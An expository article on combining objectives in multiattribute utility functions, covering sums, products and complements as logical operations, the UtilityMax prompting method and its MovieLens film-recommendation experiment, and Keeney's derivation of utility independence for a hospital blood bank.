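# Combining objectives in a utility function with sums, products and complements

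## Utility functions, indicators and the arithmetic of AND, OR and NOT

A multiattribute utility function is a formula that gives a single number to an outcome with several features that matter, which lets people compare outcomes that are better in one respect and worse in another. Decision theorists call these features attributes. Each attribute is a measured quantity that shows how far an outcome achieves one objective. For a car buyer, the attributes might be engine size, brand and price; for a patient, they might be length of life and state of health. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) traces the practical use of these functions to the 1960s, when work by Howard Raiffa and Ward Edwards gave rise to the field of decision analysis.

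Analysts usually build the formula from parts, because few people can state their preferences over whole outcomes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales give the example of someone buying a desktop computer. Two machines that differ only in brand are easy to compare, but it is much harder to compare a machine with a faster processor and a larger screen to a cheaper one with more storage and memory. Analysts commonly find a single-attribute utility for each attribute, from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, and then combine these numbers.

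An analyst can combine objectives by adding them, multiplying them, or first subtracting one of them from 1. In a sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. In a product, a zero on any objective makes the whole product zero, so the objectives are joint requirements. The complement, one minus an objective, gives credit when the objective fails. The sum resembles the logical word OR, the product AND, and the complement NOT. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026), which describes a method for giving language models a formula to maximise instead of a verbal request, uses these same labels. The resemblance is exact for some of the operations but loose for the sum.

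### Expected utility and its scale

Most choices have outcomes that nobody can foresee with certainty. Decision theorists represent an option of this kind as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

Expected utility theory recommends the option for which this number is highest.

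For this purpose a utility function must do more than rank outcomes, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The best outcome is being dry with no umbrella to carry, followed by being dry with an umbrella, and then being wet. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, but the better choice changes because the gap between the best and middle outcomes equals the gap between the middle and worst in the first case, and is twice that gap in the second.

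Multiplying the whole utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, never changes which option is chosen. If every utility U becomes aU + b, with a > 0, then each option's expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b, so the options stay in the same order. Rescaling only one part of the formula, such as a term of a sum or a factor of a product, can change the order, depending on how the parts are combined.

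The same freedom allows an analyst to set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which gives the numbers in between a concrete meaning. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, describes the procedure. The decision maker compares getting an outcome for certain with a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of p at which the two are equally attractive. Replacing every outcome of an option with its equivalent lottery reduces the option to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the option's expected utility. In the umbrella example with the first set of numbers, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.5 on this scale. Leaving it at home gives only a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so the walker should take it. The procedure is the same for outcomes with several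 attributes, but it becomes tedious when there are many outcomes.

### Indicators

Logic is easiest to apply to an objective that has only two states, success and failure. An indicator is a variable that is 1 if a stated condition holds and 0 if it does not. If the condition holds with probability p, the expected value of its indicator is 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p. Maximising the expected value of an indicator therefore maximises the probability that its condition holds.

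A threshold turns a graded quantity into an indicator. Marom suggests replacing the vague condition that a recommendation is good with the condition that the user rates it 4 or higher on a five-point scale. The language model can then estimate the probability of a definite event. The indicator loses some detail, since ratings of 4 and 5 count the same, as do ratings of 1 through 3. For some decisions that detail doesn't matter. *Decision making with multiattribute performance targets*, a 2007 paper in the journal Operations Research, concerns decision makers whose utility depends only on whether performance meets a target.

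### The truth table

Let x and y be the indicators of two conditions. There are four possible cases:

| x | y | Product, xy | Inclusive OR, x + y − xy | Plain sum, x + y | Complement of x, 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The product xy is 1 only when both conditions hold, which is what AND means. The complement 1 − x swaps 1 and 0, as NOT does. The formula x + y − xy is 1 when at least one condition holds, which is what OR means in logic. This formula also follows from the other two operations, because "at least one holds" means "not both fail", and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) expands to x + y − xy.

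The plain sum differs from inclusive OR in the bottom row, where both conditions hold and the sum is 2. Halving the sum would bring it back to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing any choice, but no rescaling can remove the extra credit for satisfying both conditions. The sum rises by 1 with each condition satisfied, while inclusive OR rises by 1 only with the first and the product only with the second. The plain sum equals inclusive OR plus AND, because x + y = (x + y − xy) + xy.

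Marom loosely calls the sum "logical OR", but accurately describes it as a form for substitutable objectives, each of which adds to the total. The sum equals inclusive OR only when the conditions cannot hold together, as when a parcel arrives either on Monday or on Tuesday. In other cases the designer must choose between them. If a traveller who asks for a hotel with a pool or a beach only wants somewhere to swim, the second amenity adds nothing and inclusive OR is right. If the traveller would enjoy each for its own sake, the sum is a better fit.

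The formulas also differ in the information they require. The expected value of the sum is the probability of one condition plus the probability of the other, whether or not the conditions are related. The expected value of the product is the probability that both hold, which the separate probabilities do not determine. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the simplest version of the method, Marom assumes that the conditions are independent once the answer is fixed, so the separate probabilities can be multiplied.

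### Two gambles

Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles. Gamble A achieves both objectives with probability 1/2 and neither otherwise. Gamble B always achieves exactly one.

| Formula | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, xy | ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Inclusive OR, x + y − xy | ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Plain sum, x + y | ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 | 1 | Indifferent |

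Option A has an even chance of achieving both objectives or neither, while B always achieves exactly one. Someone who needs both should therefore take A, and someone who needs only one should take B. The plain sum gives the two options the same expected utility, because the expected number of objectives achieved is one in each case and the sum's expected value does not depend on whether successes occur together.

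Economists have long used a comparison of this kind to classify preferences. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, consider a person who cares about wealth and health. In one 50-50 gamble, the person loses either some wealth or some health. In the other, the person loses both or neither. They call someone who always prefers the first gamble correlation averse, and someone who always prefers the second correlation loving. In their version, a coin decides which good the person loses in the first gamble, so each good is equally likely to survive in either gamble and only the pairing differs. This change does not affect the scores in the table. Inclusive OR therefore expresses correlation aversion, the product expresses correlation loving, and the sum is on the borderline between them.

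Having more of one good can make the other more or less valuable. A correlation-averse person suffers less from losing money when in good health than when in bad health, and so would rather keep losses of money and health apart. The cross derivative of the utility function measures how the value of a little more wealth changes as health improves. Eeckhoudt and colleagues prove that a person who maximises expected utility is correlation averse exactly when this derivative is never positive. The derivative is −1 for x + y − xy, 0 for x + y, and +1 for xy.

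Eeckhoudt and colleagues trace the concept, which is older than its name, to Bruno de Finetti in 1952 and credit Scott Richard with bringing it into economics. *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (Richard, 1975) presents it as a type of risk aversion that arises only with several attributes, and shows that the additive form does not have it. Even if a designer builds strong risk aversion into each single-attribute utility, the expected value of their sum does not depend on whether the bad results tend to occur together.

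Neither attitude is more rational than the other, and Eeckhoudt and colleagues decline to recommend one. Money may be worth less to a person too ill to enjoy it, or worth more because it can buy comfort and care. The evidence they cite is also mixed. One study of workplace injuries found a positive cross derivative, while a later study by the same researchers, limited to minor injuries, found it almost always negative. A person may also fit neither class, since the sign can change with their level of wealth and health. The choice between a product, a sum and inclusive OR is therefore a claim about how someone values getting good things together, and it can only be checked by asking about that person's preferences.

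### From yes-or-no conditions to degrees

The same formulas can take graded utilities between 0 and 1 as inputs. With single-attribute utilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.4, inclusive OR is 0.9, the plain sum is 1.3 and the complement of the first is 0.2. However, some laws of logic no longer hold. Listing a requirement twice does not change a product of indicators, because x·x = x when x is 0 or 1, but listing a utility of 0.8 twice gives 0.64. A designer who includes two measures of the same objective will therefore penalise any shortfall in it twice.

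The utilities in the graded formulas can be read as probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility also imply choosing the action most likely to meet a target. A utility of 0.8 then means a 0.8 probability that the level achieved will meet the target. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* extends this approach to several attributes and compares it to reliability engineering. A system with parts in series works only if every part works, which corresponds to AND, while a system with parts in parallel works if any part does, which corresponds to OR.

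The extension needs assumptions because two separate utilities do not determine the utility of a combination, just as two separate probabilities do not determine the probability of both events. Abbas, in *The Algebra of Utility Inference*, gives the example of a person who loves classical music and action films but has little wish for both at the same time. No formula that uses only the two separate utilities can account for this. Abbas therefore proposes a rule modelled on the one for joint probabilities, in which the utility of X and Y together is the utility of X multiplied by the utility of Y given X. The simple product is the special case in which having X makes no difference to the utility of Y.

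A more general result in Abbas's 2010 tutorial connects the graded formulas to the truth table. Suppose that preferences among lotteries over either attribute do not depend on the fixed level of the other, a condition known as utility independence. Let u and v be the two single-attribute utilities, and let c₁₁, c₁₀, c₀₁ and c₀₀ be the overall utilities of the four extreme outcomes: both attributes at their best, only the first, only the second, and neither. Then the utility of every outcome in between is

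U = c₁₁uv + c₁₀u(1 − v) + c₀₁(1 − u)v + c₀₀(1 − u)(1 − v)

Substituting the four extreme values from a column of the truth table gives the formula at the head of that column. The values 1, 0, 0 and 0 give uv, and 1, 1, 1 and 0 give u + v − uv. Halving the plain sum's values gives 1, ½, ½ and 0, which produce (u + v)/2. A decision maker who meets the condition therefore only has to judge the four extreme cases and the two single-attribute utilities. The lover of music and films does not meet it, because turning up the music is an improvement when the screen is dark but a nuisance when a film is on.

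## A film recommender that needs comedy and romance together

Someone who asks for "comedy and romance movies" may want films that are both, or may be happy with some comedies and some romances. Marom designed UtilityMax Prompting for requests like this, which contain several objectives and leave open how they combine. Marom's example is a trading agent told to maximise profit at a "medium" level of risk, where the language model must guess what "medium" means. In UtilityMax Prompting, the person writing the prompt states the goal as a formula and asks the model for the answer with the highest expected utility.

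The prompt defines a random variable for each objective, with a distribution that depends on the answer, and then sets out three steps. The model generates some candidate answers. For each candidate it estimates the expected value of every variable separately and puts the estimates into the formula. It then returns the candidate with the highest result. For a film a that has to belong to both genres, the formula would be

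O(a) = P(comedy | a) × P(romance | a)

where the vertical bar means "given". The prompt contains no solved examples, and the designer needs no separate way of scoring answers, which some other methods of improving prompts require. The price is that everything depends on the model's own estimates.

### Turning a request into a formula

The formula follows the rules already introduced: a product for AND, a sum for OR, a complement for NOT, and thresholds that turn continuous variables into indicators. For example, "no films over two hours" combines a threshold with NOT and becomes one minus the probability that the running time exceeds 120 minutes. Marom also allows weights, which he says matter in sums but drop out of products. He allows negative weights too, which express a penalty and behave differently from NOT.

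Marom advises designers to define each variable in a formula as an observable event, because a model's training data describe such events more consistently than they describe happiness or quality. His test is whether the same phrasing might appear in a news article, a product review, a technical report or a scientific paper. "The candidate is a good fit for the role" fails this test, so he replaces it with the candidate completing the probation period and still being employed after six months. He accepts that a narrow definition can miss things that matter. An employee may stay for six months because no other job came up, and the formula would count that as a success.

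The designer next splits the request into single conditions and sorts them with one question: if a candidate fails this condition entirely but does very well on all the others, is it still in contention? If the answer is no, the condition is a gate. If the answer is yes, it is a quality contributor, whose failure should lower the score without eliminating the candidate. Marom multiplies the gates together, adds up the quality contributors, and multiplies the two results:

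U = (product of gates) × (sum of quality contributors)

Suppose a user wants a romantic comedy, preferably under two hours long and with a happy ending. Comedy and romance are gates, and length and ending are quality contributors. The table gives invented probabilities for three films and compares this form with a plain sum and a pure product of all four conditions, assuming the conditions are independent for any given film.

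| Film | Comedy | Romance | Under two hours | Happy ending | Gates × sum | Sum of all four | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.8 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 0.18 |

Each formula picks a different film. The plain sum picks B, which is certainly not a romance, because its other merits make up for that. The pure product rejects A for its sad ending, although the user preferred a happy one but didn't require it, and picks C, which may well not be a romantic comedy. The mixed form picks A.

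The mixed form also has a weakness, because a film can pass every gate and still score 0. A film that is certainly a romantic comedy but runs for three hours and has a sad ending scores 1 × 1 × (0 + 0) = 0, the same as film B. The quality contributors therefore act together as one more gate, since at least one of them has to hold. If a request has only one quality contributor, the formula becomes a pure product and the preference becomes a strict requirement, which contradicts the definition of a quality contributor. A designer can fix this by adding 1 inside the bracket. The long, sad romantic comedy then scores 1, film A scores 1.62, C scores 0.86 and B still scores 0. The designer has to choose the size of the added constant, which sets how much credit a film gets for passing the gates alone.

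Marom tells designers to group conditions joined by "or" and add them. But if a film only has to be a comedy or a romance to qualify, inclusive OR is the better factor, because multiplying by the sum would double the score of every romantic comedy.

Researchers on self-driving cars use the same combination of gates and a weighted sum. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores the paths driving systems plan, has used this formula, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes:

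Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC means the car causes no collision, and DAC means it stays within the drivable area. If the car fails either test, the score is zero. TTC is based on the time to a possible collision, C is comfort and EP is progress along the route. A path that passes both tests, with full marks for TTC, none for comfort and 0.6 for progress, scores (5 + 0 + 3)/12, or about 0.67. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the measures are split this way because breaking one driving rule should make the score zero, while comfort and progress allow compromise.

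Deciding which measures go in the sum and which act as gates is still a matter of judgement. TTC concerns safety, but it is in the sum, so a path that fails it completely can still score 7/12 through comfort and progress. The benchmark's extended score has four gates instead of two. It also waives the penalty when the human driver in the same scene broke the same rule, evidently because the designers found an absolute gate too strict in some cases.

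### Why separate estimates need an assumption

UtilityMax has the model estimate each variable separately, so the model must be able to calculate the expected utility from those separate estimates. Marom therefore limits the method to utilities whose expected value is a sum of products, where each factor is the expected value of a function of one variable. A pure product has one term, a plain sum has one term for each variable, and the mixed form has one term for each quality contributor, multiplied by all the gates.

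For two variables X and Y, and a given answer, the expected value of the product is

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two variables tend to be high or low together. Multiplying the separate estimates is correct only when the covariance is zero. It is zero if the variables are conditionally independent, meaning that once the answer is fixed, learning the value of one variable gives no information about the other.

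The model's uncertainty about one particular film matters here, not whether romances in general tend to be comedies. Suppose the model assigns an unfamiliar film a 0.5 probability of being a comedy and a 0.5 probability of being a romance. The table shows three joint probability distributions that fit those estimates.

| Belief about the film | Probability of both genres | Product of the separate estimates |
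|---|---|---|
| It is either a romantic comedy or a war drama | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The two genres are unrelated | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It is either a pure comedy or a pure romance | 0 | 0.25 |

The product is right only in the middle row, and its errors can change which film the model recommends. For example, the model might compare the film that is either a romantic comedy or a war drama with another whose genres are independent and have a probability of 0.65 each. The product gives 0.25 for the first film and about 0.42 for the second, so the model would recommend the second. But the first is more likely to be a romantic comedy, with a probability of 0.5 against about 0.42.

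If a film is a comedy with probability p and a romance with probability q, the probability that it is both is at least p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p and q. When both are 0.9, the true value lies between 0.8 and 0.9, so the product, 0.81, is off by at most 0.09. The error from assuming independence can be largest when the model's probabilities are far from 0 and 1, and it is almost zero for famous films whose genres the model predicts with near certainty.

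Ratings can depend on genre too. Suppose a film is equally likely to be a romance or not, and a user would give it 2 stars if it is and 5 if it isn't. The expected rating is 3.5, and multiplying it by the 0.5 probability of romance gives 1.75. The correct expected value is 0.5 × 2 = 1, because the user gives 5 stars only when the film is not a romance.

A plain sum does not need the independence assumption. All three beliefs in the table give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Inclusive OR does need it, because it contains the product xy. In the mixed form, the gates must be independent of one another and of each quality contributor, but two quality contributors may be related, because no term contains both. For example, the calculation would still hold if short films had happy endings more often than long ones.

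Marom's other way of making products work is a chain of prerequisites, which he calls binary gating. Here some variables can be 1 only if earlier ones are. Consider an email proposing a joint experiment. The recipient has to read it before replying, and has to reply before agreeing. The probability of an agreement is then

P(reads) × P(replies | reads) × P(agrees | replies)

The model estimates each step on the assumption that the previous step has succeeded. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds however strongly the steps are related. The last variable in the chain can also be a quantity, such as the money the recipient contributes. Its expected value only needs to be right when the earlier steps succeed, because the product is zero otherwise.

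A chain can also branch. A recipient who reads the email might reply or forward it to a colleague. If the sender values both, the expected utility is P(reads) × [P(replies | reads) + P(forwards | reads)]. Marom calls this a path-sum utility, in which each final result adds to the total only if its prerequisites hold. When the formula multiplies final results together, he must also assume that they are independent once their prerequisites have been met.

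The same method works for the two genres, although neither is a prerequisite of the other. The designer can ask for the probability that the film is a comedy and the probability that it is a romance given that it is a comedy, then multiply them. For the three beliefs in the table, the second probability would be 1, 0.5 and 0, giving the correct products of 0.5, 0.25 and 0. This resembles Abbas's rule for utilities, in which the second factor is the utility of Y given X. The model has to estimate a conditional probability, which may be harder than estimating two separate ones.

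### The MovieLens experiment

Marom tested the method on MovieLens 1M, a public set of about one million film ratings. The model received the first 100 films a user had rated, with ratings from 1 to 5, and had to recommend ten of the next 50 films the user had watched. A recommendation counted as a match only if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had rated it 4 or higher. The model did not receive the ratings of the 50 films or any genre labels.

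He selected 20 users at random from those with a history of at least 150 films and at least five matches among the 50. Each model answered 20 times for each user and prompt, because its answers vary from one run to the next. There were three prompts:

- Basic told the model that the user was in the mood for comedy and romance movies.
- Harsh told it that the user was only interested in comedy and romance movies, and that it should suggest nothing outside these genres.
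- UtilityMax asked it to maximise the expected rating × the probability of comedy × the probability of romance.

Precision@10 is the share of the ten recommendations that match. NDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit to matches near the top of the list and equals 1 for the best possible ranking. The last column gives the p-value of a test comparing UtilityMax with that row's baseline on NDCG@10.

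| Model | Prompt | Precision@10 | NDCG@10 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basic | 0.418 | 0.570 | 0.0028 |
| | Harsh | 0.421 | 0.559 | 0.0006 |
| | UtilityMax | 0.471 | 0.664 | |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.532 | 0.739 | 0.0068 |
| | Harsh | 0.518 | 0.712 | 0.0042 |
| | UtilityMax | 0.578 | 0.788 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 0.417 | 0.575 | 0.0014 |
| | Harsh | 0.449 | 0.601 | 0.0032 |
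| | UtilityMax | 0.496 | 0.667 | |

UtilityMax did best on both measures with all three models. Its precision was 0.046 to 0.050 higher than that of the better of the two baselines, or about half a film more in each list of ten. Precision cannot exceed 0.5 for a user with only five matches among the 50 films, so the improvement is larger than it sounds. More forceful wording did not reliably help, as Harsh did worse than Basic on both measures with GPT-5.4 and on NDCG@10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

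Marom used one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the size and direction of the difference for each user. He first averaged each user's 20 runs, so each test is based on 20 pairs of numbers. Multiplying each p-value by six, a strict correction for his six comparisons, still leaves the largest at about 0.04. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain in ranking, at least for users like these. He did not run these tests on precision.

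### What could explain the gain

Unlike the baselines, the UtilityMax prompt contains a product and tells the model to list candidates, judge each one on three separate counts, calculate a score and sort by it. Any of these steps might improve the recommendations by itself. Marom credits the formal specification, which he thinks removes the ambiguity about how objectives combine, but the experiment doesn't test the formula separately from the procedure around it.

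The baseline requests also don't make clear that each film must belong to both genres, which is what the evaluation tests. A pure comedy is a reasonable answer for someone in the mood for "comedy and romance movies", and arguably it does not fall outside "these genres" either, but the evaluation counts it as a failure. The product in the formula specified that each film had to belong to both genres, but an ordinary sentence such as "Every film must be both a comedy and a romance" could have done the same. The formula beat two ambiguous requests, but how it would compare with a clear one is unknown.

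No prompt used a sum either. Adding the expected rating and the two probabilities would probably have done worse on this task, because a high expected rating could make up for the wrong genre. A pure comedy with an expected rating of 4.8 would score 4.8 + 1 + 0 = 5.8 and beat a romantic comedy with an expected rating of 3.7, which would score 5.7. With the product, the pure comedy scores 0 and the romantic comedy 3.7. However, a model may not follow this arithmetic closely when it compares 50 films. A test with the same instructions and a sum in place of the product would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of operation. There appears to be no independent test of the method so far, and the experiment did not try the mixed form with gates and quality contributors.

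The rating factor cannot rule a film out, because a rating from 1 to 5 never reaches zero. Even the worst rating leaves a film with a fifth of the score that the best would give it. A romantic comedy that the user would certainly give one star scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. It ranks above a film with an expected rating of 5 and a probability of 0.4 for each genre, which scores 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The expected rating also poorly predicts whether a film meets the evaluation's condition. A film that is sure to get 3 stars and a film with even odds of 1 and 5 both have an expected rating of 3, but only the second can count as a match. Following Marom's own advice on thresholds would have avoided both problems. Replacing the expected rating with the probability of a rating of 4 or higher gives a factor that can fall to zero, and under conditional independence the product then equals the probability of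 a match.

Another difficulty is that the models may have seen the data in training. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues studied this for MovieLens 1M in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (2025). According to the summary in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026), they retrieved 80.76% of the film records from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and 7.65% from Llama-3.3 70B, and found that memorisation was associated with better recommendations. Each film record contains the title and genres, so a model that has memorised the records has also memorised the genre labels that the experiment withheld. Ratings seem harder to extract. When Colacicco and colleagues used automatically optimised prompts on two small Llama models, they recovered up to 26% of the film records and almost none of the ratings.

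Marom suggests that GPT-5.4 may have scored highest under every prompt because the test data overlapped with its training data, but notes that UtilityMax still improved its results. Memorisation alone cannot explain the differences between the three prompts, since all of them ran on the same models. It may still have helped UtilityMax more, because only that prompt has the model estimate the probability of each genre, which might lead it to recall a stored label. For films the model does not know, those estimates would be less certain, and the independence assumption would matter more.

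### Whether models estimate the parts well

Marom expects the method to fail with models that estimate probabilities poorly, and says they might even do worse with it than with an ordinary request. He did not measure how good the estimates were in his experiment. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which language models often gave logically inconsistent answers to fact-checking questions involving negation, conjunction and disjunction. A designer builds a UtilityMax formula from these same operations.

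Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models more directly. He asked each model for the probability of a claim and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. Some claims were true only if all their sub-claims were true. One calculation for these claims used a linking sub-claim. Because the whole claim fails if the link is false, its probability is the probability of the link multiplied by the probability of the claim given the link. This is the same two-step chain as for comedy and romance.

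Across all the items that involved an unstated fact, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were on average within 2 percentage points of the answers they calculated. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had much larger gaps on claims with several sub-claims when the evidence was in words instead of numbers, and for probabilities near one half, these gaps would average about 16 and 20 percentage points respectively.

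Estimating each part separately and combining the estimates with a formula did not always make a model more accurate. Among the items with large gaps, Gemini's calculated answer was more accurate than its direct answer in 64% of cases. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculated answers had larger errors on average than the direct ones. These comparisons rest on 16 to 32 cases per model, and the items involved subjects such as fault logs and invented claims, so they provide little evidence about film recommendations.

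Potash also found that larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so designers can check a model's estimates without knowing the correct answers. For a few films, they can ask the model for the probability that the film is both a comedy and a romance, and compare it with the product of the separate estimates. A wide gap means that at least one of the estimates is wrong, or that the two genres are not independent for that film.

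## A hospital blood bank and the test for utility independence

Marom leaves the choice between a sum and a product to the designer's judgement. An analyst can also ask a decision maker about gambles and work out the formula from the answers. Ralph Keeney did this with a hospital nurse for his 1969 MIT doctoral thesis, *Multidimensional utility functions*, supervised by Howard Raiffa.

The nurse ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If she ordered too little, doctors would ask for blood the hospital didn't have. If she ordered too much, some would pass its legal lifetime, which was 21 days in most American hospitals at the time, before anyone needed it. The two attributes were shortage, the percentage of requested blood that was not in stock, and outdating, the percentage of blood that expired unused. A researcher named Jennings had built a detailed model of a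 hospital's blood inventory and used it to compare ordering policies on these two measures. But no inventory model could determine how much outdating was worth accepting to reduce shortage, because that depended on someone's preferences.

In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) reports that the nurse's preferences satisfied utility independence for both attributes, and that the resulting function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. She had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training, but he felt the assessment went very smoothly. This and later cases led him to suspect that a willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. These are an analyst's impressions of his own work with one person, so they show that the procedure is practical but are weaker evidence of its accuracy.

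### Testing the condition with gambles

One attribute is utility independent of another if a person's preferences among lotteries over the first do not depend on the fixed level of the second. To test this for shortage, the analyst could ask the nurse two questions, which use invented percentages here:

- Outdating will be 2% whatever happens. What certain level of shortage would be exactly as bad as a coin toss between no shortage and a shortage of 10%?
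- Outdating will be 10% whatever happens. What certain level of shortage would be as bad as the same coin toss?

The answer to each question is the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Suppose the nurse first says 6%. This is worse than the gamble's average of 5%, so she would accept a little extra shortage to avoid the risk of 10%. If she says 6% again, she has passed this test. If she says 8%, her attitude to risky shortages depends on outdating, and the condition fails. The analyst repeats the questions with other gambles and other levels of outdating, then fixes shortage and asks about gambles on outdating. Both rounds are necessary because the condition can hold in one direction and fail in the other.

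The nurse can pass the test even if outdating affects how much she cares about shortage. For example, a reduction in shortage might matter twice as much to her when outdating is low. As long as every reduction matters twice as much, her certainty equivalents stay the same.

No set of answers can prove that the condition holds, because it covers infinitely many lotteries. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, therefore treat such tests as a way to eliminate formulas that are clearly wrong. They advise analysts to look for easy choices in which the decision maker would violate the condition deliberately and for a good reason. People give inconsistent answers when a choice is complicated, so a violation there is weak evidence of what they want.

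Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, arrived at the condition through John Pratt's measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, which compares the curvature of a utility function to its slope. He first required that this measure for one attribute not depend on the levels of the others, and called this risk independence. But the measure only works for a single numerical attribute with a smooth utility function, and Keeney also assumed that utility increases with the attribute. He removed these limits by restating the condition in terms of lotteries, and renamed it utility independence. The new version covers attributes such as shortage, where less is better.

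### Deriving the formula

Let x be the level of shortage and y the level of outdating. Their single-attribute utilities, u₁(x) and u₂(y), run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The overall utility U is 0 when both attributes are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. The scaling constant k₁ is the value of U when shortage is at its best level and outdating is at its worst, and k₂ is the value of U when shortage is at its worst level and outdating is at its best.

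Two utility functions that give the same preferences among all lotteries can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Because shortage is utility independent of outdating, fixing y at any level leaves a function of x that differs from u₁ only in this way. The multiplier f and the constant g may depend on y:

U(x, y) = g(y) + f(y)·u₁(x)

At the worst shortage, u₁ is 0, so g(y) = U(worst, y). At the best shortage, u₁ is 1, so g(y) + f(y) = U(best, y). Substituting these gives

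U(x, y) = [1 − u₁(x)]·U(worst, y) + u₁(x)·U(best, y)

For any level of outdating, this interpolates linearly between the utilities of the worst and best shortage levels. If u₁(x) is 0.5, the overall utility is halfway between those two utilities.

The derivation has so far used only one of the two conditions. Because outdating is also utility independent of shortage, U(worst, y) and U(best, y) must each be a constant plus a multiple of u₂(y). The first rises from 0 to k₂ as outdating goes from worst to best, so it equals k₂u₂(y). The second rises from k₁ to 1, so it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(y). Substituting both expressions gives

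U = (1 − u₁)·k₂u₂ + u₁·[k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂]

and multiplying out the brackets gives

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

This is Abbas's formula with 1, k₁, k₂ and 0 as the utilities of the four extreme outcomes. Keeney reached an equivalent result by another route in his 1971 paper, and also showed the converse, that a person whose utility function has this form satisfies both conditions. He writes the coefficient of the product as k·k₁·k₂, where k is the interaction constant. On the scale used here, k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂), which has the same sign as the coefficient.

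The analyst therefore needs only two single-attribute utilities and two constants from the nurse. The utilities come from her certainty equivalents. For example, if shortage ranges from 0 to 10% and she considers a certain shortage of 6% as good as a 50–50 gamble between those extremes, then u₁(6%) = 0.5.

The lottery procedure that Abbas describes gives the two constants. Suppose they are k₁ = 0.7 and k₂ = 0.2. The product u₁u₂ then has a coefficient of 1 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.1, and an outcome with u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 has a utility of 0.35 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.475.

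### Expected utility when both attributes are uncertain

An ordering policy leads to uncertain levels of shortage and outdating. Keeney shows that if these two attributes vary independently, the analyst can replace each with its certainty equivalent and calculate the utility of the resulting pair. In a blood bank they probably are not independent, because under a fixed ordering policy, high demand would tend to increase shortage and reduce outdating.

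The resulting error is the covariance of u₁ and u₂ multiplied by the coefficient of the product. Suppose next month is equally likely to be busy, with u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 1, or quiet, with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5. The expected value of u₁u₂ is 0.5, but multiplying the two averages gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which is 0.0625 too high. With the invented constants, the coefficient is 0.1, so the error is about 0.006. A pure product, like the one in the film recommender, has a coefficient of 1, so the error would be the full 0.0625.

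### How utility independence can fail

Winterfeldt and Fischer describe a person choosing between 15 dollars for certain and a gamble with equal chances of winning 100 dollars and losing 50. If the person also receives a colour television whatever happens, they might take the gamble, because the television would be some consolation for losing 50 dollars. Without the television, the loss might feel more serious, and they might take the 15 dollars.

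Someone who switches in this way always prefers more money to less and having the television to not having it, so the problem appears only when the analyst asks about gambles. If −50 dollars is the worst level of money and 100 is the best, choosing the gamble means that the utility of 15 dollars is below 0.5, and refusing it means that the utility is above 0.5. No single function u₁ for money can satisfy both conditions, whatever the values of k₁ and k₂. Preferences can also violate utility independence by reversing direction, as when a person prefers a longer life in good health but a shorter one in a state they consider worse than death.

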